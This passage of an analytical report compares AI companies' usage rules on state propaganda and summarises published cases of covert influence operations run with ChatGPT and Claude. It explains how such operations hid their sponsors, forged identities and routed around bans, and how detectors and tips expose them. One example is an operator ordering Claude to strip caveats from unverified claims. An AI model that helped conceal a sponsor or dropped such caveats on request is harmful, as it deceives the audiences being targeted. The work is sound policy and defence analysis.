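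OpenAI's separate advertising rules classify persuasion about "public policy" as political content. Its definition of campaigning doesn't mention public policy, which suggests that the company left policy persuasion out on purpose. I would not rely on that inference to advise the ministry, and a customer who needs to know should ask OpenAI.

The ministry may also need permission because OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. A defence ministry's videos about a contested border would probably fall under this rule, and a tourist board's would not. It is less clear whether a foreign ministry's would.

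If the neighbouring country called a referendum on the border, OpenAI's policy would clearly forbid the same signed scripts as messaging about a ballot measure, however open the ministry was about its role.

If the ministry left its name off and no vote was due, a reviewer would have to argue that the omission was deceitful. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) helps somewhat, since the company promises there to act against people who mislead others about "the origin of AI-generated content". But "origin" could refer to the machine that made the content or the government that commissioned it. OpenAI's investigations of covert influence operations, such as the one into the International Burke Institute, show that it does act against hidden state campaigns, though a customer can learn this more easily from those cases than from the policy.

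### Google, Microsoft, SpaceXSI and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and older. ConductAtlas found the December 2024 text still in place on 21 October 2026. Google forbids fraud and "other deceptive actions", impersonating a person without disclosure, and misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes. The policy's provenance clause applies only to customers who claim that a human alone made the content. A fake newspaper could comply with that clause by adding an AI label, as it could under the EU AI Act, so Google could forbid it only by treating it as one of the "other deceptive actions".

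Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, so the ministry with the cholera warning could apply for one. Customers whose accounts Google restricts can appeal, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services (version 2.0, April 2025) bans fake accounts, "automated inauthentic activity", and claims to speak for any person, company or government body without explicit permission. The last ban would not stop a ministry from publishing its articles as a local newspaper's own if the newspaper agreed, even though readers would not know who wrote them.

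Microsoft's code also restricts open campaigns more than most policies do. Customers may not simulate the voice or image of politicians or government officials "even with their consent". A minister therefore can't use a synthetic copy of their own voice to address people in a neighbouring country in the local language, even in a video that carries the ministry's name. The rule protects people who would never notice the label, but it also denies honest ministers a useful tool.

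The same code covers Microsoft's voice products, which matter because a cloned voice is an easy way to fake a source. If a customer's application lets outside users create synthetic voices, each user may clone only their own voice. They must read out a script generated for the occasion, and the application must not accept existing recordings. These controls should stop someone from cloning a well-known newsreader's voice using only a recording, but they don't stop a willing actor from reading a ministry's script while posing as an ordinary citizen.

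Like OpenAI, Midjourney has a subject-matter rule, and its terms forbid making images for political campaigns. SpaceXSI (2026), a policy from August, has no clause on politics or influence operations, but it forbids customers to create fake accounts, hide their use of AI, remove watermarks, or misrepresent "documents, records, identities". These rules would cover an invented reporter or a forged White House paper. The xAI (2025) policy told customers not to mislead people about the "nature and source of Outputs". The company probably meant that customers should disclose their use of AI, but the wording was broad enough to cover a hidden sponsor. The 2026 policy does not include it.

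Meta cut the list of banned activities in the global terms for its AI assistant from 14 to 8 in 2026, The Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported. All six deleted items covered practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring and predictive policing, and none concerned persuasion. Meta's clearest rule on foreign propaganda is its standard on inauthentic behaviour, which applies to posts on Facebook and Instagram, whichever company's model wrote them. In a filing covering late 2023, Meta told California's attorney general that it handled foreign political interference under that standard.

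The table applies each company's rules to the border campaign, assuming the content is accurate, no vote is due, and the customer lives in a permitted country. In the grey version the posts carry no name, and in the black version they appear in a fake local newspaper with an invented reporter. For Meta, the table uses the rules that come with Llama 4, which anyone who accepts its licence can download.

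| Company | White: signed by the ministry | Grey: no name | Black: fake local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No clause forbids it | Forbidden if the ministry hides its role on purpose | Forbidden by several clauses |
| OpenAI | No clause clearly forbids it, but the lobbying and national security rules might | No clause on sponsors; the ban on deceit might apply | Forbidden as deceit |
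| Google | No clause forbids it | No clause on sponsors; the ban on deceptive actions might apply | Probably forbidden as a deceptive action |
| Microsoft | No clause forbids it, if the AI content is disclosed and imitates no official | No clause on sponsors | Forbidden as inauthentic activity |
| SpaceXSI | No clause forbids it, if the use of AI is open | No clause on sponsors | Forbidden as a false identity |
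| Meta (Llama 4) | No clause forbids it | No clause on sponsors | Partly covered by bans on impersonation and fake engagement |

If no clause applies to a use, a customer can reasonably assume that it is permitted. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

The companies differ most in the grey column, which is also where a state can most easily adapt. A ministry that dropped the invented reporter and published unsigned posts instead would move from a clear violation to a doubtful one under most of these policies.

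### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others can run it on their own computers. They can attach rules to the licence. Llama 4's rules forbid disinformation, impersonating people without consent, and faking online engagement. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of medical models, similarly bans impersonation and passing off machine output as human.

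The developer of a downloaded model can't see prompts or close a user's account. The licence lets it sue, or ask a website to remove a modified copy. Those steps could worry a registered business such as LKM, the French agency behind the fake news sites, because it has an address and could lose customers, but an intelligence service has little to fear from them. Some licences have no rules about use, including the MIT licence, a standard software licence under which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025.

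Many customers rent models from a hosting company. The host can set rules and look for misuse, but the developer may not see how the models are used. According to ConductAtlas, Meta states that it doesn't receive prompts or answers when customers use its models through a hosted platform. Whether anyone notices a propaganda campaign then depends on the host.

### Where the customer is

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in Russia, China or Iran. Anthropic forbids customers from giving anyone access in breach of its Supported Regions Policy, or reselling Claude through unauthorised channels. In September 2025 it also barred companies that are more than half owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI now requires approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, which should make it harder to reach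 them through a reseller.

These restrictions apply whatever the content. When a company closes an account in Moscow or Tehran, that doesn't show it would forbid the same content elsewhere. A French public broadcaster, for example, could request the kind of captions for which the Russian state broadcaster's employee lost an account, as long as the captions were accurate.

Location rules also weaken the claim that a ban on concealment treats all governments alike. China's foreign ministry may not use Claude even for a signed and accurate video, while its rivals' foreign ministries may. The ministry probably loses little, since China has capable models of its own, but Anthropic can't claim to hold every government to the same rules.

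The main evidence of how a company applies its rules on persuasion is how it treats customers it was willing to serve. The Kenyan operator with the batches of fifty tweets is better evidence than the Iranian propaganda bodies, because Anthropic does business in Kenya and couldn't object to where the requests came from. LKM's fake newspapers are useful for the same reason, though nobody has shown that a government paid for them.

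## Cases the AI companies have published

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations whose accounts it had banned since the previous December. It tied four to states: two to Russia, one to Iran and one to the United Arab Emirates. Private firms, local political operators and an exiled opposition movement ran the other five. OpenAI published Russian and Chinese cases in February, June and August. In nearly all the state-linked cases, readers could not have known that a government was involved in what they were reading. The main exception was a group of Russian state newsrooms that published under their own names.

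### Russian newsrooms

Four people used Claude to write for Russian state media. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of the Russian state news service Sputnik. This editor had Claude turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles, which ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, the state news agency. A contractor supervised by a presenter at Sputnik's Spanish service used Claude to write articles for it in Latin American Spanish. An employee had Claude write captions and voiceovers based on material from newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece aired. Sputnik Africa posted one of Claude's texts word for word on its X account.

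That post is white propaganda, because Sputnik Africa put its name on it. But the contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent and presented Kremlin-friendly stories as local commentary. The former editor's stories appeared across a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets, so a reader who looked for confirmation would find the same claim elsewhere and might think a second newsroom had checked it. The KGB had used the *Patriot* letter in much the same way.

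In one of these operations, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. A rule about hidden sponsors would not have stopped Sputnik Moldova from publishing those claims under its own name. Anthropic's bans came too late to help Moldovan voters, since the earliest date from December.

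Anthropic found the accounts through its own detection systems and was highly confident that the text went to state media, partly because it could match some of Claude's output to published items. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

### Radio Lengo Songo

A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station on 98.9 FM in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). Anthropic judged that the operator was the local media coordinator of Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, is thought to have taken over Politology in late 2023.

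The operator supplied the talking points, most of them for the country's government and Wagner and against France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings, some for the president's spokesperson. It also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operation offered places on SputnikPro, a Russian training scheme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster, which then carried Russian state material as if it were ordinary programming.

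Listeners heard a Central African station, and many of the voices were probably Central African. *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* (Peruchon, 2024) recounts how the same organisation used local reporters, as described by Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist who took part in its campaigns. The station is therefore grey propaganda, a real outlet that hides its owner. The operator also used original design files to forge gendarmerie and defence ministry documents, which are black propaganda.

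Claude's refusal to name real people as militants matters more given the station's history. In May 2024 Radio Lengo Songo published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. Other media in the region repeated the accusation. All Eyes on Wagner disputes it, citing 1,400 leaked pages from Politology.

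The same researchers gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation, and they independently confirmed who was involved. Without them the operator might have continued much longer, since a request for a radio script in French about France's misdeeds is not suspicious by itself. Listeners did not have Anthropic's findings while the scripts were on air. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reported that an opposition platform in the country asked for an official investigation after Anthropic published them.

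### Witnesses for the UN

Anthropic found a single operator using Claude against UN experts as part of a larger campaign to destroy the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement founded in Egypt. According to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026), the experts have accused the UAE of backing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, and the UAE denies it.

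The operator ran about 300 social media accounts that posed as independent influencers. The operator also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss group and published human rights reports written by the state, and compiled dossiers on 18 members of the European Parliament and on the UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

For a session of the UN Human Rights Council, the operator had Claude write testimony for two named people, and used the identity of a real Sudanese rights organisation to make them seem like independent local witnesses. The operator instructed Claude not to mention the UAE in either speech. This is black propaganda, and the prompts are very clear evidence of the concealment. Under GAO's test, it would not matter whether the two speakers believed their testimony.

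A file of standing instructions, which the operator loaded into hundreds of sessions, revealed the sponsor by naming senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. An internal report called the influencer network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence" and found that the operator had paid for the influencer network.

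What happened in Geneva is less clear. Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Council in its list of trends, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of it reached its intended audience. Whether it did matters more than the influencers' view counts, because a few dozen diplomats at a hearing on Sudan have more say over the UN's response than many casual readers on X.

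### The think tank with borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, needed AI for only a small part of its work. The banned users had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's articles. They also had it write replies to writers on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles on the institute's website.

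The users' efforts to hide that they were Russian looked suspicious, even though a post that recommends an essay on migration policy looks harmless. OpenAI's investigators found the copied articles through the posts.

One of the users also designed logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of them in Russian. One channel posed as an American outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

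Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contacted some of the institute's supposed experts for *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. One did not know that the website was using her name. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University said she had no connection with the site, which offered a real article of hers for download. Two others, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded.

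The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. It correctly said that other people's use of its publications did not prove cooperation or funding, but that does not explain the dead experts. Whoever runs the website evidently read OpenAI's report, because the article credited to the Australian food scientist was soon credited to one of its real authors instead.

The borrowed names make this black propaganda, but it may not be state propaganda, since OpenAI did not show that the users worked for the Russian state.

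### Iranian and Chinese operations

The Iranian accounts belonged to people at three bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (which sends cultural attachés abroad), a seminary-based propaganda office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. One user wrote that the attachés' job was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The Mashhad office repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina account attributed false claims to American research institutes, including Brookings and RAND, a case of black propaganda. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three bodies through the users' own remarks, institutional branding on their documents, and public sources that confirmed several people's roles.

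OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, partly through emails made to look as if foreign residents had sent them. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", on several platforms.

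The user's reports also described police officers posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. OpenAI could confirm parts of this from public posts but could not check the rest. Officials who write status reports have the same reason to exaggerate as the KGB officers who wrote to Moscow. But the least flattering figure in the reports is probably reliable: of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

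OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that outsiders should judge this case by the size of the institution behind the posts rather than by the number of likes. Institutional size is a reasonable measure for harassment, which can frighten a dissident even if nobody else sees it, but a worse one for persuasion, since a large office can produce a great deal that no one reads.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, both probably in China. One group posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, often alongside links to genuine news stories. Its users probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, a conclusion based partly on uploaded work reports. The other group made cartoons attacking American tariffs and asked for them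 to show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Its users' vocabulary resembled that of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, employed them.

A reviewer applying a rule against falsehood might well have approved the electricity posts, because Americans do disagree about whether data centres push up household bills. The posts misled readers about who was behind them. OpenAI had its own interest in the case, since it needs data centres, and accounts connected to the tariff group had spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

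### Campaigns without a known client

Anthropic traced two of its nine operations to companies that sold influence, and could not show that any government had bought it.

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, ran its roughly 70 fake news sites from one shared set of servers and registered their domains within ten weeks in 2025. On 11 September that year, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. These links let Anthropic tie the sites to one operator, but neither the servers nor the timing showed who was paying. The slant of the Congo articles makes Congo's government an obvious suspect, but does not prove that it paid.

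BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul firm behind "Malaysia Pulse", showed more signs of a link to a government. Its platform held data on millions of voters across all 222 parliamentary constituencies and ran about a thousand fake X accounts. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, which could have come from a party worker, a rich supporter or the firm itself, showing off its product. The firm also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

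If an AI company banned hidden campaigns only after proving that a state was behind them, LKM and BBS could have kept their accounts. Both put false authors' names on their articles, which a reviewer could see without knowing the client. Enforcement is therefore simpler if a company forbids everyone from hiding a sponsor, as Anthropic's policy does, and treats a state's involvement as making a case more serious.

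### How investigators find the sponsor

The strongest evidence usually came from what the operators typed or uploaded. The Iranian, UAE and Chinese police cases all rest largely on documents that operators carelessly shared with an American company. Access data, such as VPN use and phone numbers, can help show where someone is, but seldom who employs them. Public sources can connect a name in a prompt to a job, or a paragraph of AI output to a published article.

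Investigations often began with a tip, as in the Central African and Kenyan cases. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to an account, probably in Russia, used to write articles for African newspapers. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's research database, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI saw the drafts and the instructions from the user's manager, and Meta could see fake African news pages with administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

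Since these methods favour investigators when the operator is careless, the published cases probably overstate how often companies can name a sponsor.

### Why detectors produce so many false alarms

Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to covert state campaigns. It builds a detector that catches 90% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, and a detector that good would be hard to build.

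The detector finds 90 of the 100 covert accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 innocent customers. If each flagged account took half an hour to review, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work, to check them all. A company that banned every flagged account without review would close about 111 innocent accounts for every covert one.

Some innocent customers would be more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops and to praise a minister, so a detector trained on those tweets would also flag a lot of ordinary marketing. Translators, exile newspapers and foreign students who ask ChatGPT to make their English sound native could be wrongly flagged too.

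A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 covert accounts and only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining accounts would be covert. But the mistakes would not really be independent, because both checks would flag a Russian-speaking exile who uses a VPN and writes about politics.

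A tip is an easier way to improve these results, because it narrows the search. If researchers point to 200 accounts, 20 of them covert, the same detector would flag 18 covert accounts and about two innocent ones. This is a large part of why outside groups like All Eyes on Wagner matter, and why it is risky for a company to act on a detector's flags alone.

### Which campaigns reached people

Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic reports that content had the widest authentic reach where state media distributed it, through channels including FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television. The table shows where the main campaigns appeared and which Breakout Scale category Anthropic or OpenAI gave them.

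| Campaign | What the audience saw | Colour | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Russian state outlets, and some channels posing as independent | Mostly white | None given |
| Radio Lengo Songo | A Central African radio station | Grey, with black forgeries | Four |
| "Dr Godsin" | An academic writing in African news outlets | Black | Low end of Four |
| UAE network | Influencers and human rights groups | Black | Three |
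| Iranian institutions | Foreign writers and ordinary citizens | Mostly black | Three |
| International Burke Institute | An Israeli think tank | Black | Low end of Three |
| LKM Company | Local news sites | Black, client unknown | Two |
| BBS platform in Malaysia | A local news site and ordinary X users | Black, client unknown | Two |
| Chinese groups of June 2026 | Ordinary Americans and other X users | Black | One |

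The published cases show that established channels reach people and new fake accounts mostly don't, but they don't show that openly attributing a message helps it reach more people. Anthropic did not assign a category to the state newsrooms, and the only audience figure it published for them is about 2,000 views for one Telegram post. Radio Lengo Songo did not tell its listeners that Russia ran it. The satellite and shortwave broadcasts in these cases belong to the media of the exiled Iranian opposition, which is not a state.

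In February, OpenAI reported that users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write content for Rybar's own accounts and for others with no declared connection to it. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote the tweets on the same day, so the difference in views was almost certainly due to the accounts.

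States can own channels with large audiences more easily than most, and a rule against hidden sponsors doesn't affect the broadcasters they run openly. If attributed campaigns persuade people about as well as the experiments on RT suggest, and also reach more of them, an AI company that serves state broadcasters may add more influence over public beliefs than it prevents by closing fake accounts. That is a reason to apply the rules on falsehood most strictly where the audience is largest, since a claim that Claude has marked as unverified does more damage on television than in a tweet with 57 views.

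Covert campaigns with low reach can still be harmful. Some reached nobody because the company caught them early, and the "Godsin" articles got into real news outlets even though the campaign's Facebook pages had few followers. Bans don't always end a campaign. An Anthropic official told Axios that some banned operators had moved to open-source models (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

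### Who chooses the cases

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other investigations they ran, how many failed to identify a sponsor, or how many closed accounts belonged to innocent customers. Counting published cases by country therefore cannot show which governments run the most hidden campaigns.

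The list of accused states may also be skewed. Russia, China and Iran are rivals of the United States, where both companies are based, though the UAE is not. None of the cases here ties a campaign to the American government or a European one. Those governments may not use commercial AI this way, they may be more careful, or the companies may look less hard. A report on misuse would also have no reason to include an army with an approved contract.

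Attributed campaigns are missing from the published cases mainly because of how the companies define what they investigate. OpenAI investigates influence operations that hide the identity or intentions of the people behind them. In March 2025 the White House's official X account posted an AI-generated cartoon, in the style of Studio Ghibli, of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman. Many people found it cruel, but the White House did not hide that it had posted it.

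## When the government is the customer

Most of the operators in the published cases hid their identities from both the AI company and the public. A government agency with a contract gives the company its real name but may still want articles that readers will not trace back to it. The company then knows the source and has to decide whether readers should know it too.

The question is most pressing for the United States. Its armed forces buy models from American companies, have asked in writing for AI that can influence foreigners, and since 2020 have run hidden campaigns of a kind those companies ban.

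### What Anthropic lets governments do

Anthropic's usage policy allows exceptions for "certain governmental customers". Under this clause, Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", as long as it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't specify which governments qualify, or name any prohibition that every contract must keep.

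Anthropic has publicly described one set of exceptions. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, its June 2024 announcement, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including spotting covert influence campaigns. It kept all other restrictions in place, including those on disinformation campaigns. A page on exceptions in the company's help centre, under *Safeguards*, has carried the same promise in nearly the same words.

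Both texts give their exceptions as an example, so other contracts could have different terms. The 2024 exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low grade on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, and Anthropic has since placed its strongest models above that level. Disinformation campaigns remained barred for the agencies and models in the 2024 announcement, but outsiders can't tell what a government with a different contract may do.

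The definition of disinformation also matters. In the current policy, that heading covers misleading information and fake personas, so a contract that kept those bans would still prohibit an army from inventing a reporter. The ban on hiding a sponsor comes under a separate heading, so the promise might not cover an army that wanted accurate articles about road-building for a news site that never mentioned the army. Anthropic could settle this by stating publicly that no government contract lifts the ban on hidden sponsorship.

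### OpenAI's "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI (2024) described an internal review for approving national security work, in which its product policy and national security teams assess each proposed use against the company's policies and values.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified networks of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the central clause, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The company lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The published clauses don't mention propaganda, persuasion or influence operations, so they don't forbid a hidden campaign aimed at foreigners if it is lawful. American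 law restricts government propaganda much less abroad than at home.

In March OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. That probably makes little difference to propaganda, because the military's regional commands and special operations units conduct its influence work. OpenAI also kept control of the safeguards around the models, including classifiers that check whether the department respects the red lines. It could also build classifiers to catch fake local newspapers, but it would struggle to justify blocking them if the contract has no rule against them.

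Much of the contract is secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The American news site sued the government to obtain the pages. Officials blacked out the entire section on system oversight in OpenAI's February contract. The Intercept is a harsh critic of military AI and is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it quotes the documents at length.

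An earlier version of the contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Refusals matter for propaganda because they can stop a text before anyone publishes it. OpenAI said that this version was the Pentagon's draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right, but officials blacked out the corresponding passage of the February contract.

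OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published in July, sets out the company's principles for such partnerships, which also cover its existing work for the Department of War. It rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment, and uses that evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability. The five-page document does not mention influence work.

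The ban on evading accountability comes closest to covering covert campaigns, since a government arguably avoids answering for a message when it leaves its name off. But the ban concerns the laws, audits and approvals that govern officials, and a covert campaign that every required official has approved evades none of them. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up "a body of 'case law'", but it plans to share those precedents inside the company and announce only changes to the principles, so the public might never learn that it had approved a covert campaign.

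A government can also get a company's models through another supplier. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reported that while OpenAI's terms still banned military use, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which the ban did not cover.

### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned its services from government use. A federal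 judge overturned the designation in August.

The public dispute did not address influence work. In a later statement Anthropic wrote that its "only concerns" had been the two exceptions. Perhaps its existing contract already barred disinformation and the Pentagon didn't mind, or perhaps Anthropic was willing to allow some influence work. The public statements don't settle which is true, but they show that a contract for any lawful use with only those two exceptions would have left the military free to order hidden propaganda for foreign audiences.

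### What the military wants to buy

In 2025, US Special Operations Command circulated a list of technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes a request for AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The system would monitor online discussion, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly messages could cite. It would also examine the profiles of people who tried to discredit the command's messages and write messages tailored to them. Planners could rehearse a campaign on simulations of whole societies.

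It is unclear from the quoted passages whether the messages would carry an American name. The request for source material is worrying either way, because a government that secretly writes evidence and later cites it is doing what the KGB probably did with the *Patriot* letter. A spokesman for the command said that humans would oversee the tools and that the work follows American law and does not target Americans.

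RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) concluded that the department needs generative AI for influence work but lacks investment and a unified effort. RAND thought the technology could greatly improve analysis, planning and assessment, but warned that it was a tool, not a solution. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the Joint Special Operations University, urges special forces to build AI into their doctrine, including for analysing public mood and responding to deepfakes.

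Staff shortages may explain some of this demand. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2023 that unfilled jobs had reduced the capacity of the special operations centre for online influence. In 2024 it found that the Army was failing to recruit, train and keep enough people for influence work. Software that writes and answers posts would be an obvious substitute.

### The record since 2020

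During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubt about Chinese vaccines and other medical aid. Reuters uncovered the campaign, and Interaksyon republished the investigation as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The posts called China's Sinovac vaccine fake, though the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that nobody could measure the campaign's impact, but that Sinovac was the only vaccine available in the Philippines at the time.

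This was black propaganda with false content, and its audience had good reason to care about both the disguised source and the false claims. It was a real covert health campaign like the hypothetical cholera warning, except that the government used secrecy to discourage people from protecting themselves, because it feared losing influence to China. An AI company asked to waive its rules for covert health messages would have no easy way to tell the two kinds of campaign apart.

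In 2022 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and researchers at Stanford exposed Twitter and Facebook accounts that promoted bogus news articles hostile to Russia and Iran. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had secretly run them. The accounts drew a small audience and embarrassed the Pentagon.

A more recent project comes closer to open propaganda. *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) describes La Tilde, a news site in Spanish and English that mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations. The site has no bylines. A small link at the bottom leads to a page that calls the site a product of a media organisation funded by the United States government but doesn't mention the military.

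The evidence for military control is good but incomplete. A defence official told Biddle that the site works for Special Operations Command South, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. When asked about the command's role, its spokesman sent the text of the site's own disclosure and declined to comment further. US Southern Command, the wider regional headquarters, denied funding or operating the site. A detection service judged some articles to be AI-written, and a promotional video showed a newspaper with a garbled headline. Those signs suggest the site's makers used generative AI, but they don't show whether AI runs the site or which company's model the makers used.

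DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) lists what Pentagon policy requires every military influence programme to specify, including its target audience, themes, funding and attribution. Nothing in the published text requires planners to name the United States as the source. Regional commanders submit programmes to the defence secretary's office for approval before they begin, and officials there review continuing programmes every year. The inspector general checked three series of messages from Africa Command and found that it had planned, conducted and measured them according to the rules, though officials blacked out much of the report.

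### May a company favour its own government?

An AI company that served these programmes would be helping the US government do what it bans the Russian government for doing. OpenAI's principles give the fullest defence of treating governments differently. The company says the United States is its home jurisdiction and that it operates under US law. It also argues that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states had advanced AI and democracies did not. It doesn't promise to serve every American ally, since it will also consider human rights and oversight. Amodei similarly holds that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions.

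Legal authority alone can't justify the difference, because Iran's propaganda bodies also act lawfully under Iranian law. Accountability is a better argument, because American voters can replace their government, Congress can investigate it, and a free press can expose it, as Reuters did. This is a good reason to trust an American agency with intelligence analysis, but a weaker reason to help it deceive foreigners, because the people it deceives, such as the Filipinos who read the fake accounts, can't vote out the government responsible.

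The chain of command did not prevent the campaign either. The general in charge of special operations in the Pacific had pressed his superiors in Washington to respond to China this way.

Supporters also appeal to defence. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia use AI to run influence campaigns at scale, and that countering them probably requires AI at scale too. This may well be true, but the need for scale doesn't explain why the replies should be anonymous. The military could sign its replies and still publish them at the same scale. It would lose some readers who distrust the United States, but the experiments on RT give some reason to expect that a signed message can still persuade those who read it.

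Deceiving enemy soldiers is different from deceiving civilians. Andrew Lohn, a former official at the National Security Council, said he would not be so concerned if a raid's defenders expected helicopters from the east when boats were coming from the west. Armies have long used such tricks, and enemy soldiers have no right to know who is speaking to them. A company could write a narrow exception for operations against opposing forces without allowing fake newspapers for civilians, although a false rumour about a landing can easily reach civilians as well as soldiers.

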